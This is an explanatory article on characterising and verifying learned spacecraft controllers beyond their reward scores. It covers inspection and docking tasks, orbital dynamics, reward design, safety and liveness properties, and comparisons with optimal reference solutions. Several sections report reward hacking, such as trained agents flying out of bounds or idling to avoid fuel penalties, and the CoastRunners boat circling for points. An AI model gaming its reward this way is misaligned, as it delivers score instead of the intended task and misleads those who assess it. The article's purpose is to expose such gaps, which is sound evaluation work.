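# How to characterise and verify what a learned spacecraft controller does, beyond its reward

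## What a learned spacecraft controller is, and what its reward leaves out

A learned spacecraft controller is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in measurements of a spacecraft's position and motion and returns a thrust or torque command. Engineers build a simulator, define a reward, a number that scores each step of a simulated flight, and let a reinforcement learning algorithm adjust the network to raise the total reward. Most of the computing happens on the ground before launch, and the finished network needs little computing power on board, which is a large part of the appeal. Research groups have trained such controllers for docking, inspection and planetary landing, and two were tested in orbit in 2025.

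A controller's score is a poor description of how it flies. A controller with a good score might hold its position by thrusting constantly, drift along an orbit that requires no fuel, or do well from almost every starting point but collide with its target from a few. Someone who has to approve the controller needs to know which of these it does.

### The inspection task

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection Using Illumination* (van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2023) describes an example task that several later studies reuse. A passive spacecraft, the chief, flies on a circular orbit around Earth. A 12 kg spacecraft, the deputy, starts 50 to 100 m away and has to see the chief's whole surface while using little fuel and never colliding with it.

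The simulated chief is a sphere of 10 m radius with about a hundred evenly spaced points on it. A point counts as seen once the deputy has a clear view of it while it is sunlit. Viewed from the chief, the Sun goes round once per orbit, which takes about 102 minutes, so the task takes roughly half an orbit (some 3,060 seconds) however well the deputy flies.

The basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits onto this task as follows.

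- The observation is what the network receives every 10 seconds. Here it is eleven numbers: position, velocity, the Sun's angle, how many points the deputy has seen so far, and the direction of the largest cluster of unseen points.
- The action is what the network returns: a thrust of up to 1 newton, forwards or backwards, along each of three axes.
- The policy is the function from observation to action, in this case a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each.
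- An episode is one simulated flight from a random start. It ends when the deputy has seen every point, comes within 15 m of the chief's centre, strays beyond 800 m, or uses up two orbits' worth of time.
- The reward $r_t$ is the number that the learner gets at each step $t$. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

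The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Van Wijk and colleagues set it to 0.99 per 10-second step, so a reward half an orbit away counts for about 5 per cent of its undiscounted value. Much of the benefit of saving fuel comes on that time scale.

Most of the studies discussed below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains two networks together, the critic and the actor. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current state. The actor is the policy itself, and each update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted and less likely if it turned out worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive for large changes in any one update, because they can ruin a working policy. After training, the engineers freeze the actor and fly it without the critic.

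### What a deputy does when it stops thrusting

Near the chief, the deputy's motion follows the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. They use Hill's frame, whose origin sits on the chief, with $x$ pointing away from Earth, $y$ along the chief's direction of travel and $z$ at right angles to the orbit. In the form that Quinn, Gopu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Based Reward Function Validation for Multi-Agent On Orbit Inspection*, print, with thrust $u$ and deputy mass $m$, they are

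$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + \frac{u_x}{m}$$

$$\ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{u_y}{m}$$

$$\ddot{z} = -n^2z + \frac{u_z}{m}$$

where $n$ is the angular rate of the chief's orbit, about 0.001 radians per second for the inspection task. Set the thrust to zero and each remaining term has a plain physical effect.

- $3n^2x$ drives the deputy away from the chief's altitude. A deputy above the chief accelerates upwards, one below accelerates downwards, and at twice the offset the acceleration doubles.
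- $2n\dot{y}$ bends forward motion upwards and backward motion downwards.
- $-2n\dot{x}$ makes a climbing deputy fall behind and a sinking one pull ahead.
- $-n^2z$ acts like a spring. It pulls the deputy back towards the plane of the chief's orbit, so that a sideways offset swings from one side to the other and back once per orbit.

No term contains $y$ alone. Being ahead of the chief or behind it produces no acceleration by itself.

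Put together, these effects carry an idle spacecraft a surprisingly long way. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, give the closed-form solution for unpowered flight. For a deputy released at rest at height $x_0$ directly above the chief, it reduces to

$$x(t) = (4 - 3\cos nt)\,x_0, \qquad y(t) = 6(\sin nt - nt)\,x_0$$

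After one orbit, the deputy returns to its original height but is $12\pi x_0$ behind, nearly 38 times the initial offset. If it starts 100 m up, it crosses the 800 m boundary of the inspection task after about 32 minutes without firing a thruster.

Pilone and Bucchioni (2026) write in *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* that an inspector has no rest state, which is very nearly right. Under the equations of motion, a deputy can stay still directly ahead of or behind the chief on the same orbit, but from there it sees only one side of the chief. Anywhere else, it needs thrust to avoid drifting along a path that may loop around the chief or lead away from it.

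### One reward, term by term

Van Wijk and colleagues build their reward from three parts, $r = r_{points} + r_{\Delta V} + r_{crash}$.

The first pays 0.1 for every point that the deputy sees for the first time. The second charges for fuel:

$$r_{\Delta V} = -w\,\Delta V, \qquad \Delta V = \frac{|F_x| + |F_y| + |F_z|}{m}\,\Delta t$$

The reward penalises delta-v, the change of velocity that the thrusters command during the step, as a proxy for fuel use, with weight $w$. The last part is a penalty of 1 if the deputy comes within 15 m of the chief's centre.

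The weight on the fuel penalty in the reward changes during training. It starts at 0.001 and rises by 0.00005 whenever the policies in training cover more than 90 per cent of the points on average, and it falls by the same amount if coverage drops below 80 per cent. Its maximum is 0.1, which is also the value used for evaluation.

With the delta-v penalty at its final value, missing one point lowers the reward as much as using 1 m/s of delta-v, and a collision lowers it as much as missing ten points or using 10 m/s. Training optimises the average reward, so a policy that collides in one episode out of a hundred loses 0.01 per episode from the collision term, the same as if it used an extra 0.1 m/s on every flight. It also loses the reward for any points it had not yet seen when it collided. No mission operator would accept a 1% collision rate to save 0.1 m/s per flight, and that trade is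 hard to find by looking at the total reward.

The reward's three terms leave out the shape of the path, whether the thrust comes in a few bursts or continuously, how fast the deputy passes at 16 m, and where it drifts after it has seen the last point. Dunlap and colleagues address the drift in a later, more elaborate reward. It gives a bonus of 1 for finishing, but a penalty of 1 instead if the deputy, left to coast, would hit the chief within two days. Their reward still has no term for speed near the chief, and the finished policies they trained without a safety filter broke the study's distance-dependent speed limit in 4.2 per cent of time steps.

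### Similar totals, different motion

In one version of the task, if the deputy sees all 99 points without colliding, its undiscounted total reward is 9.9 minus a tenth of its delta-v. Two such flights with the same delta-v therefore score the same, however else they differ.

Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on the inspection task with different sets of inputs, repeating each training run with ten random seeds. Two policies that received only position and velocity, and differed only in their seed, flew from the same starting point. Both saw every point and used a similar amount of fuel, but they followed very different flight paths. Policies that also received the Sun's angle and the direction of unseen points flew more alike across seeds, each moving outwards and then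 circling the chief clockwise.

These two example flights show that equal scores can hide different motion, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. The same study's averages suggest a worse problem. A higher total score can go with a lower success rate, where success means seeing all 99 points.

| Inputs besides position and velocity | Total reward | Points seen | Delta-v (m/s) | Success rate |
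|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 98.7 | 13.6 | 83% |
| Count of points seen, direction of unseen points | 8.7 | 92.4 | 4.8 | 28% |
| Sun's angle, direction of unseen points | 9.3 | 98.3 | 3.2 | 71% |

The policies in the second row leave about six more points unseen than those in the first, which costs them some 0.6 in reward. They also burn about 9 m/s less, which is worth 0.9. By total reward they are the better inspectors, and they finish the job about a third as often. An operator who needs every point would choose from the first row, the one with the lowest total of the three. (The figures are interquartile means, averages over the middle half of the results, so the worst quarter of flights does not enter them at all.)

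### Flying out of bounds

The clearest case of a reward producing the wrong behaviour comes from the harder version of the inspection task that Dunlap and colleagues studied. In this six-degree-of-freedom version, the deputy controls its orientation as well as its position and has to point a camera at the chief. The reward subtracts 0.02 per m/s of delta-v and adds up to 1 in total for inspecting the points. Leaving the 800 m region ends the episode with a penalty of 1.

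An agent is the learner together with its current policy. Early in training, agents that had not yet learned to get any reward from inspection flew out of bounds instead of incurring the penalty for using fuel, even though the reward also penalised leaving throughout.

Rough arithmetic helps explain this. An untrained policy that fires at half force along each axis uses 1.25 m/s per step and so loses 0.025 in reward every 10 seconds, or about 30 over a full two-orbit episode. A dash straight outwards from 100 m, at full thrust on one axis, reaches the boundary in a little over two minutes and loses about 0.2 in reward for fuel, plus the penalty of 1. An agent that cannot yet inspect therefore loses far less by leaving than by continuing to fire at half force. Switching the thrusters off loses even less, but in most cases the deputy still reaches the boundary, because one that starts at rest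 more than about 12 m above or below the chief drifts past 800 m within two orbits.

Dunlap and colleagues added a small reward for staying in the region, 0.001 per step for the first 3,000 seconds, up to a total of 0.3. They report that it helped, and suggest this may be because a reward at every step gave a better signal early in training than a single penalty at the end. The reward offsets the penalty for 0.05 m/s of delta-v per step, so it favours policies that stay in the region and use little thrust.

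Other groups have met the same problem. Van Wijk and colleagues found that their agents learned to end the episode as quickly as possible when the fuel penalty was too high, and practically ignored fuel when it was too low, which is why they used a sliding value of $w$. Quinn and colleagues, who trained three inspectors to photograph a target together, report that leaving the region quickly and taking no action at all were both very common policies. They overcame this with constant rewards for staying in the region and a fuel penalty that started near zero. When they raised the penalty too quickly, the agents went back to using no fuel. The final balance was also delicate, and nobody could have predicted from the formula where the behaviour would switch. Inspectors actively steered when the penalty per m/s was 40 per cent of a perfect image's value, but around 50 per cent seemed to be the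 limit before they simply drifted.

Such outcomes are generally called reward hacking, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) define in *AI Finds A Way* as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. They distinguish flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints. With a flawed reward, the behaviour is valid under the scoring rules but doesn't achieve the intended goal. In an environment with too few constraints, the agent exploits a bug or an omission. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two is unclear. The out-of-bounds flights fall on that boundary because they required both a penalty for fuel use and a rule that ended the episode at 800 m.

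It is debatable whether the spacecraft that flew away are a full case of reward hacking. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which an agent trained on the game's score circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. It scored on average 20 per cent above human players. Flying away was the best option available to an unskilled spacecraft agent, but it scored only around −1, while the finished policies of Dunlap and colleagues averaged 2.15. An assessor who looked only at total reward would therefore notice the departing spacecraft at once, but would mistake a controller that behaved like the CoastRunners agent for an excellent one.

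### What it does, why, and what it can never do

So an assessor has to ask directly what the policy does, why it does it, and what it can never do. Recorded trajectories can show what the policy does, given measures that do not come from the reward and a way of telling one kind of motion from another. Finding out why takes experiments on the inputs and the training conditions, like the comparison of inputs by Hamilton and colleagues. No number of sample flights is enough to establish what the policy can never do. If a policy completes 100 random episodes without a collision, its true collision rate could still be close to 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and the average would not show which starting states are dangerous.

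Claims about "never" need exact statements, and computer science has two standard forms for them. A safety property states that something bad never happens. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, apply both to a docking task in two dimensions, where the deputy has to reach the chief and the state consists of four numbers, $x$, $y$, $\dot{x}$ and $\dot{y}$. The safety property is a speed limit that tightens as the deputy gets closer:

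$$v \le 0.2 + 2n\,d$$

where $v$ is the deputy's speed in metres per second and $d$ its distance from the chief in metres. At 100 m this allows about 0.4 m/s, and at the chief itself 0.2 m/s. The liveness property is that the deputy eventually enters a small docking region, originally a circle of 0.5 m radius around the chief.

In symbols, let $\tau$ be the set of trajectories that the system can produce and $\tau^{\infty}$ the infinitely long ones. Safety with respect to a condition $P_1$, and liveness with respect to a condition $P_2$, mean

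$$\forall \alpha \in \tau.\ \forall s \in \alpha.\ s \models P_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall \alpha \in \tau^{\infty}.\ \exists s \in \alpha.\ s \models P_2$$

In words, every state $s$ on every trajectory satisfies $P_1$, and every infinite trajectory contains at least one state that satisfies $P_2$. Both conditions apply to every trajectory, whereas the reward objective is an average over trajectories.

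The two forms differ in what it takes to refute them. A single recorded flight that breaks the speed limit disproves the safety property, because a violation is a finite trajectory that ends in a bad state. A violation of liveness is an infinite trajectory with no good state in it, and no simulation runs that long: a deputy that has failed to dock after two orbits might dock during the third. What a simulation with a time limit can test is the stricter demand that the deputy docks before the limit. (Dunlap and colleagues use the word liveness for their payment for staying in the region, which is a different thing.)

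The deputy must both obey the speed limit and reach the docking region, because one that parks behind the chief forever satisfies the first requirement and one that rams the chief satisfies the second. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, therefore use a reach-while-avoid task, in which the deputy must reach the goal from every state in a given starting set without ever passing through an unsafe state. Proofs of this kind exist for the planar docking task. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an account of the research programme behind some of this work, describes them as state of the art but also as a sign of the limits of current methods, which can handle only a few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics. The docking network that Mandal and colleagues prepared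 for proof has four inputs and hidden layers of 20 units, whereas the inspection policy of van Wijk and colleagues has eleven inputs and hidden layers of 256 units.

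## Choosing measures and reference solutions that do not depend on the reward

Most learned controllers are still too large for such proofs, so an assessor usually starts from recorded flights. To judge these flights, the assessor needs a list of requirements, each with a measure and a pass level. Reference solutions also help. These are flights that show how well the same task can be done from the same start.

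### Writing the requirements first

Evaluators should list the measures before they look at the reward curve, because someone who has seen the curve rise can easily choose a definition of success that the policy happens to meet.

*SCoCaT* (2026), a study of learned docking, computes its measures from recorded flights after training, independently of the reward, and shows how much the definition matters. Its task completion rate counts an episode as complete if the vehicle spent at least 10 per cent of the time steps inside a goal corridor, whether or not those steps were consecutive. Its hold measure requires 100 consecutive steps in the corridor. Declared success also requires the vehicle to meet a speed limit at the end of that hold. Because a vehicle that keeps drifting in and out of the corridor can complete the task without ever meeting the hold requirement, the study treats the completion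 rate as a diagnostic, not a measure of success.

A requirement should also specify when the error is measured and which flights count. *Reinforcement Learning based 6-DoF Maneuvers for Microgravity Intravehicular Docking* (2025) studies Int-Ball2, a free-flying robot inside the Japanese module of the International Space Station. A docking attempt succeeds if the robot stays within its position and orientation limits for 5 consecutive steps. The accuracy figures come from the step with the smallest position error near the end of the episode, so they describe the robot at its best moment. *SCoCaT* averages the final position error only over episodes in which the vehicle entered the corridor, so a policy that seldom entered it could still show a small error.

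Two earlier studies give usable pass levels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) counts an inspection as successful once the deputies have seen points worth 0.95 of the total weight, provided that no deputy would hit the chief if left uncontrolled for one more Earth orbit. *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* (Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar, 2020) sets limits for a simulation of the Apollo manoeuvre in which the command and service module turned round and docked with the lunar module. The table combines their levels with others that an assessor would have to take from the mission.

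| Requirement | Measure | Pass level |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection success | Weighted share of the surface seen | At least 0.95 |
| Docking success | Position error of the docking port, each axis | At most 0.15 m |
| Contact speed | Speed along the docking axis; speed sideways, each axis | 0.05 to 0.15 m/s; at most 0.1 m/s |
| Contact attitude | Angle error and rotation rate, each axis | At most 5° and 0.75° per second |
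| Closest approach | Smallest distance to the chief during the flight and one orbit of coasting after it | Outside the keep-out zone |
| Delta-v | Total for each flight | The tank's capacity less a reserve |
| Duration | Time from start to success | Set by lighting, power or the crew |
| Worst episode | Worst value of every measure above, over all test flights | The same levels |

The inspection simulators record a state every 10 seconds, and a deputy moving at 1 m/s covers 10 m in that time, so the closest-approach measure has to include the path between records. The weighted coverage measure allows 5 per cent of the weight to go unseen, which could include the one damaged panel an operator needs to see. Contact speed has a lower limit because the Apollo docking mechanism needs some forward speed to engage.

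The list should also state which failures are unacceptable however well the controller performs otherwise. *SCoCaT* places collisions and leaving the workspace in a strict constraint tier, as fatal to the mission, and docking speed, rotation rate and fuel use in a moderate tier. In the planar docking task of Mandal and colleagues, however, excessive speed near the chief is a safety violation. How serious a hard contact is depends on the hardware, not on the reward weights or the training algorithm.

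### Several seeds, and the worst flight

One good network is not enough to show that the training method is reliable, because another seed may produce a worse one. van Wijk and colleagues therefore trained ten networks for the inspection task and flew each from 100 random starts. For the simpler of their two lighting models, they report 99.83 per cent of points seen (95 per cent confidence interval 99.74 to 99.91) and a delta-v of 18.08 m/s (17.80 to 18.37).

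These figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends this average, partly because it needs fewer runs than the median to give a small uncertainty. It pairs the average with bootstrap confidence intervals. To compute each interval, the analyst repeatedly draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the average. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of these averages.

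The bootstrap works only if the existing runs are a fair sample of what training can produce. The 2021 study tested this by drawing 10,000 smaller sets from 200 runs of one algorithm and counting how often the interval from a small set contained the right value. Intervals from ten runs were good, but those from three runs were too narrow, which is unsurprising because resampling three runs can produce only ten different combinations. Flying more episodes does not make up for having few training runs, because flights by the same network share its quirks. The Int-Ball2 study flew more than 900 docking attempts for each thruster configuration, but those attempts came from only three trained networks.

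A narrow interval shows that training is repeatable, but not that the result is good. The interval for van Wijk and colleagues' delta-v is only 0.6 m/s wide, yet the policies that Hamilton and colleagues trained with different inputs differed in delta-v by more than 10 m/s.

Seeds matter even more when engineers try many designs and keep the best, since the best result may come from a lucky run. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a language-model agent that searches for good training set-ups for spacecraft control. In one rendezvous task, the comparison policy ended 4.04 m from its goal on average over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.26 m, and succeeded in about three-quarters of the test cases. To guard against lucky selection, the agent's best set-up was retested on ten fresh seeds that had not been used to select it. It averaged 0.101 m and succeeded in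 every case. The improvement is about 15 times the standard deviation between seeds, well above the study's threshold of two. Of the two leading set-ups, the one with the narrower network gave more consistent results on fresh seeds and became the final choice.

All of this describes the training method, but only one network flies, so an assessor has to test that network on its own, from initial states that were not used to select it. An interquartile mean is the wrong summary for this test because it ignores the worst quarter of the flights.

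An ordinary mean hides less of the variation between runs, but still too much, so it helps to report the maximum as well. Oestreich and colleagues report both for each measure in their test of a docking policy, which docked from all 1,000 random starts.

| Measure | Mean | Maximum | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (s) | 116 | 135 | 250 |
| Sideways position error, z axis (m) | 0.095 | 0.129 | 0.15 |
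| Final speed along the docking axis (m/s) | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Total thrust (N s) | 8,289 | 12,756 | None set |
| Total torque (N m s) | 54,685 | 73,308 | None set |

The paper gives the last two units as newtons and newton-metres, but it integrates the commands over time. The flight that used the most thrust used 54 per cent more than the average, so a tank sized for the mean would have run dry. On the z axis, the average position error leaves 5.5 cm of margin and the worst leaves 2.1 cm. For speed, the dangerous value is the minimum, because the policy arrives slowly, near the bottom of the permitted band, but the table of results gives only the maximum. Every flight docked, so no speed fell below 0.05 m/s, but how close the slowest came to that limit is unknown.

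Oestreich and colleagues used a reward to train their policy but chose which version to keep by counting successful docks, an approach other studies could copy. During training, they tested each new version from 128 extreme starts, covering every combination of the minimum and maximum values of seven starting variables. They kept a version only if it docked at least as often as the best earlier one.

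### Splitting a shortfall in two

Suppose a policy meets every requirement except the one for fuel. The engineers can use a reference solution to decide whether to train the policy for longer or change its reward.

Let $C$ be the measure that falls short, such as total thrust, with lower values better. Let $\pi$ be the trained policy, $\pi_R$ the best possible solution of the reward it was trained on, and $\pi_M$ the best possible solution of the mission's own objective. Then

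$$C(\pi) - C(\pi_M) = \big[C(\pi) - C(\pi_R)\big] + \big[C(\pi_R) - C(\pi_M)\big]$$

The first bracket is a learning failure, meaning that the algorithm did not find the solution with the highest reward. More training, another algorithm or a larger network might close this gap. The second bracket is a reward failure. The solution with the highest reward differs from what the mission requires, so this gap would remain even after perfect training.

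The first bracket can be negative, because a policy that optimises its reward imperfectly may by accident use less fuel than one that optimises it perfectly. Comparing total rewards measures the learning failure itself, since $\pi_R$ can never do worse than $\pi$ on total reward. The brackets in $C$ are more practical because they show where the wasted fuel comes from.

### The Apollo docking comparison of 2020

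Oestreich and colleagues solved both reference problems when learned docking with full control of position and attitude was new. Their spacecraft starts at rest, 20 m from the centre of the lunar module and facing the wrong way. Every second, the policy commands a thrust and a torque. The reward penalises departures from the acceleration that a linear quadratic regulator (a standard feedback law) would command, errors in attitude and rotation rate, control effort, and collisions. It includes a bonus of 1,000 for docking.

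They then used the optimal control solver GPOPS-II to compute two flights from the same starting state. The first minimises the reward's penalties for acceleration, attitude and effort. The second minimises only control effort, subject to the docking limits.

| Measure | Trained policy | Optimum of the reward | Minimum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total thrust (N s) | 6,269 | 6,126 | 5,138 |
| Total torque (N m s) | 53,428 | 54,740 | 6,681 |
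| Duration (s) | 117 | 105 | 105 |
| Final speed along the docking axis (m/s) | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.15 |
| Final attitude error (degrees) | 5.51 | 0.0001 | 8.78 |

The policy used 1,131 N s more thrust than the minimum, an excess of 22 per cent. Learning failure accounts for 143 N s of that and reward failure for 988 N s, or 87 per cent. The policy also used eight times the minimum torque, and reward failure accounts for all of the excess. The learning term for torque is negative, at −1,312, so perfect training on this reward would have increased the torque slightly. Learning failures appear elsewhere in the table, in the extra 12 seconds and the 5.51° of leftover attitude error.

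The weights in the reward explain the torque. At the start, the spacecraft is half a turn away from its docking attitude, which incurs a penalty of 80 units of reward per second. The penalty for full torque about one axis is only about 7 units per second. With these weights, the spacecraft maximises its reward by turning as fast as possible, whereas a pilot trying to save fuel, with 105 seconds available, would start a slow turn and coast.

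Oestreich and colleagues did not think they could simply delete the other terms and penalise only effort, because the penalties that made the controller waste torque also made training possible. An untrained policy almost never docks by chance, so the docking bonus by itself would give it nothing to learn from.

The exact split is uncertain, partly because it comes from a single starting state. That state was an easy one, since the average thrust over the 1,000 random starts was a third higher. The solver had to finish in 105 seconds, while the policy took 117. Given 117 seconds, the minimum-effort flight would probably have needed even less effort, which would widen the gap. The optimum of the reward is also approximate, because the solver's version leaves out the collision penalty and the docking bonus and imposes the docking conditions as constraints instead.

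The minimum-effort flight is also impractical, because it arrives at the permitted limits of speed, position and rotation rate, with no margin for sensor noise. Some of the thrust attributed to the reward in the split improved accuracy. A fairer reference would minimise effort under tighter limits, over the same duration and from many starts. These shortcomings in the reference could not plausibly explain an eightfold difference in torque.

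### Later comparisons with known optima

For some tasks, the reference solution can be calculated without a solver. In *OrbitZoo*, Oliveira, Dyreby and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to raise a satellite's orbit by 30 km from an altitude of about 2,000 km. The classic solution is the Hohmann transfer, two short burns along the direction of travel, which here are 6.16 m/s each and 3,826 seconds apart. The policy timed its burns almost perfectly, but it also pushed sideways and changed the tilt of the orbit. When the reward had no penalty for thrust in the wrong direction, the policy missed the tolerance on one of the numbers that describe the tilt. With the penalty, it came closer to the optimum, though some sideways thrust remained. This suggests that the original reward was at fault and that the penalty partly fixed it.

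*Learning-Based Stable Optimal Guidance for Spacecraft Close-Proximity Operations* (2025) compares learned guidance with the fuel-optimal solution for a four-hour rendezvous. The optimal throttle is bang-bang, meaning the engine is either fully on or fully off, and neural networks tend to blur sharp switches. The learned guidance kept the switching and stayed close to the optimal throttle, but its thrust direction was less accurate.

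The broadest comparison comes from the European Space Agency (ESA). Reinforcement learning has beaten human champions at drone racing, but ESA's *Comparing Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning for Guidance and Control in Space* (2023) points out that engineers can model a spacecraft's motion far more precisely than a drone's. With a good model, they can compute optimal flights and train a network to copy them, which is called behavioural cloning. In *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025) trained small networks both ways for four missions. These guidance and control networks, which both plan a trajectory and track it, had about 2,500 parameters.

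The example flights for cloning were built from one solution per mission, found with an indirect method, which turns the conditions for an optimal flight into equations with extra variables called co-states. Slightly changing the final co-states and integrating backwards in time gives another optimal flight from a different start, with very little computation. This produced between 240,000 and 400,000 example flights per mission. The networks took 1 to 3 hours to train.

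They used PPO for reinforcement learning, and training took 1 to 24 hours. The reward for the fuel-optimal missions directly addresses the problem in the 2020 study. It converts position and velocity errors at the end of the flight into the delta-v needed to correct them, so accuracy and fuel are measured in the same unit and the reward needs no arbitrary weight between metres and kilograms. An extra factor increases the penalty for corrections larger than the engine could deliver in the time allowed.

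| Mission | Optimised for | Cloning against the reference | Reinforcement learning against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt to a circular orbit around the Sun | Time | 5.0 days longer (0.30%) | 14.8 days longer (0.91%) |
| Earth to Mars | Fuel | 14.5 kg less, but arrives too fast | 23.2 kg more |
| Landing on the asteroid Psyche | Fuel | 0.7 kg more | 5.0 kg more |
| Landing on comet 67P | Fuel | 0.016 kg less, but lands 102 m off | 0.035 kg less |

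In the Mars row, the cloned network appears to beat the optimum because it arrived too fast, at a relative speed of 1,502 m/s against a limit of 1,000 m/s. The reference arrived at 962 m/s and the reinforcement-learning network at 380 m/s. A spacecraft that arrives faster has saved fuel that it still needs for braking. With the mission's engine (a specific impulse of 2,000 seconds), the rocket equation gives a mass of about 604 kg for the reference, 601 kg for cloning and 599 kg for reinforcement learning after all the remaining relative speed is removed. By this measure, both networks are within 5 kg of the optimum.

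Percentages can mislead in a similar way. For Psyche, Holt and colleagues' table gives gaps of 0.22 per cent of the spacecraft's remaining mass for cloning and 1.48 per cent for reinforcement learning. These figures match the masses they list, though their text gives 0.12 and 0.84. As a share of the fuel burnt, the table's gaps are about 5 and 36 per cent. A fuel requirement written as a percentage should therefore state what it is a percentage of.

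For the descent to comet 67P, the solver's reference solution was only a local optimum, which made one and a half turns around the comet in the frame that rotates with it. The reinforcement-learning network, trained without that solution, descended in half a turn, took 11.6 hours instead of 15.7 and used about a sixth less fuel. Holt and colleagues checked this result by using the indirect method to compute the last stretch of the network's trajectory, and the combined path was still better than the reference. When a policy beats its reference, an assessor should suspect either a loosened end condition, as at Mars, or a poor reference, as at 67P.

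They then ran 200 simulations with each type of disturbance. The table gives the percentage of flights that reached both the target position and the target velocity, with cloning first and reinforcement learning second.

| Mission | Errors in the start | Missed thrust | Navigation errors | Errors in the thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt transfer | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 93 | 98 / 100 | 84.5 / 98.5 |
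| Earth to Mars | 4 / 100 | 2.5 / 93.5 | 7.5 / 100 | 0.5 / 87 |
| Psyche | 22 / 100 | 64.5 / 92.5 | 82 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 67P | 100 / 100 | 19 / 96 | 0 / 74.5 | 100 / 100 |

Reinforcement learning is clearly ahead, but its lead is partly due to the set-up. The cloned Mars network broke the speed limit even without disturbances, so its low scores are weak evidence of how disturbances affect it. Its training examples also all had Mars in one place, on a fixed arrival date, while the reinforcement-learning network met the planet at different dates. Reinforcement learning trained with random starting errors and random variations in its own commands, which prepared it for this kind of test. Holt and colleagues expect that more varied examples would help cloning. The cloned 67P network's perfect score under starting errors is also hard to reconcile with its undisturbed flight, which missed by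 102 m when the stated tolerance is 5 m. The comparison uses the best network found for each mission and gives no figures for the spread between seeds.

Still, the pattern fits how the methods work. Cloning trains quickly and stays close to the optimum near the flights it copied, but it inherits any flaw in the examples and can fail badly outside them. Reinforcement learning needs no solved examples, copes better with errors and sometimes finds a route the engineers missed, but its reward needs tuning and the resulting controller usually burns some extra fuel.

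A perfect-knowledge optimum may be the wrong reference for a learned controller. Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues (2023) write in *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* that even when a reward works, it is unclear what optimality principle it corresponds to. They also discuss an argument from drone racing that reinforcement learning may succeed by defining a better objective rather than by optimising the given one better. For example, a racing drone that leaves room for gusts is slower than the theoretical optimum but wins more often. Izzo and colleagues accept this argument only for systems in which uncertainty dominates, and most spacecraft are not among them. Still, to separate learning failures from reward failures, the reference solution should be subject to the same errors as the policy, because some of the fuel that looks wasted when errors are small may be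 needed to reach the target when they are large.

### Checking the reward against the mission's product

Nobody has an optimal inspection flight to compare with the controller's, but an assessor can check whether the reward tracks what the customer wants, which is a usable picture of the target.

Quinn and colleagues did this for their three inspectors. Their reward gives each image a value that multiplies four scores,

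$$V_i = S_{\text{distance}} \cdot S_{\text{separation}} \cdot S_{\text{lighting}} \cdot S_{\text{shadow}}$$

Images score well when they are taken from about 100 m, from an angle that no other image shares, with the Sun roughly behind the camera but far enough off-axis that the inspector doesn't cast a shadow on the target. The scores are multiplied together, so an image that fails on any one of them has an overall score near zero.

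After training, Quinn and colleagues replayed recorded flights in Isaac Sim, a photorealistic simulator, with a model of the satellite ICESat-2 as the target. A virtual camera took a picture wherever an inspector had chosen to take one. They removed the backgrounds and used two programs to build 3D models from the pictures. COLMAP, which matches features between photographs, produced clean surfaces in some places but left out many sections that the inspectors had photographed. The researchers suspect that changing light caused these gaps. Instant-NGP, which uses a neural network, produced a fuzzier but more complete model that still lacked part of the satellite's body.

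So the controller had received reward for images of surfaces that never appeared in the reconstruction. No reward curve could have revealed this useful finding, but the evidence is limited because Quinn and colleagues judged the models by eye and report no numerical score, although they had the original model to compare with. A full validation would reconstruct the target from many flights with different rewards and test whether higher rewards go with smaller errors. The simulated conditions were also favourable, with a camera that always pointed at the target's centre and a perfectly removed background.

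The inspectors were so sensitive to the fuel penalty that anyone validating such a reward has to repeat the check after every change of weight. With a fuel weight of 3, the inspectors repeatedly crossed the same regions on paths that looked random, but with a weight of 4 they let orbital motion carry them around the target and used their thrusters mainly to move above and below its orbital plane.

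A reward curve can also mislead within a single flight. In another of Oliveira and colleagues' experiments, a satellite had to chase a target on an orbit 40,000 km above the Earth. The reward at each step was minus a weighted sum of the differences between the two orbits, including the difference in position along them, with no term for fuel. Training always began at an altitude of 10,000 km, but in one test that began at 5,000 km, the reward rose and then went flat. The satellite had burnt all of its fuel and stayed on the wrong orbit until the episode ended, but a flat curve might also have meant that it had settled into position.

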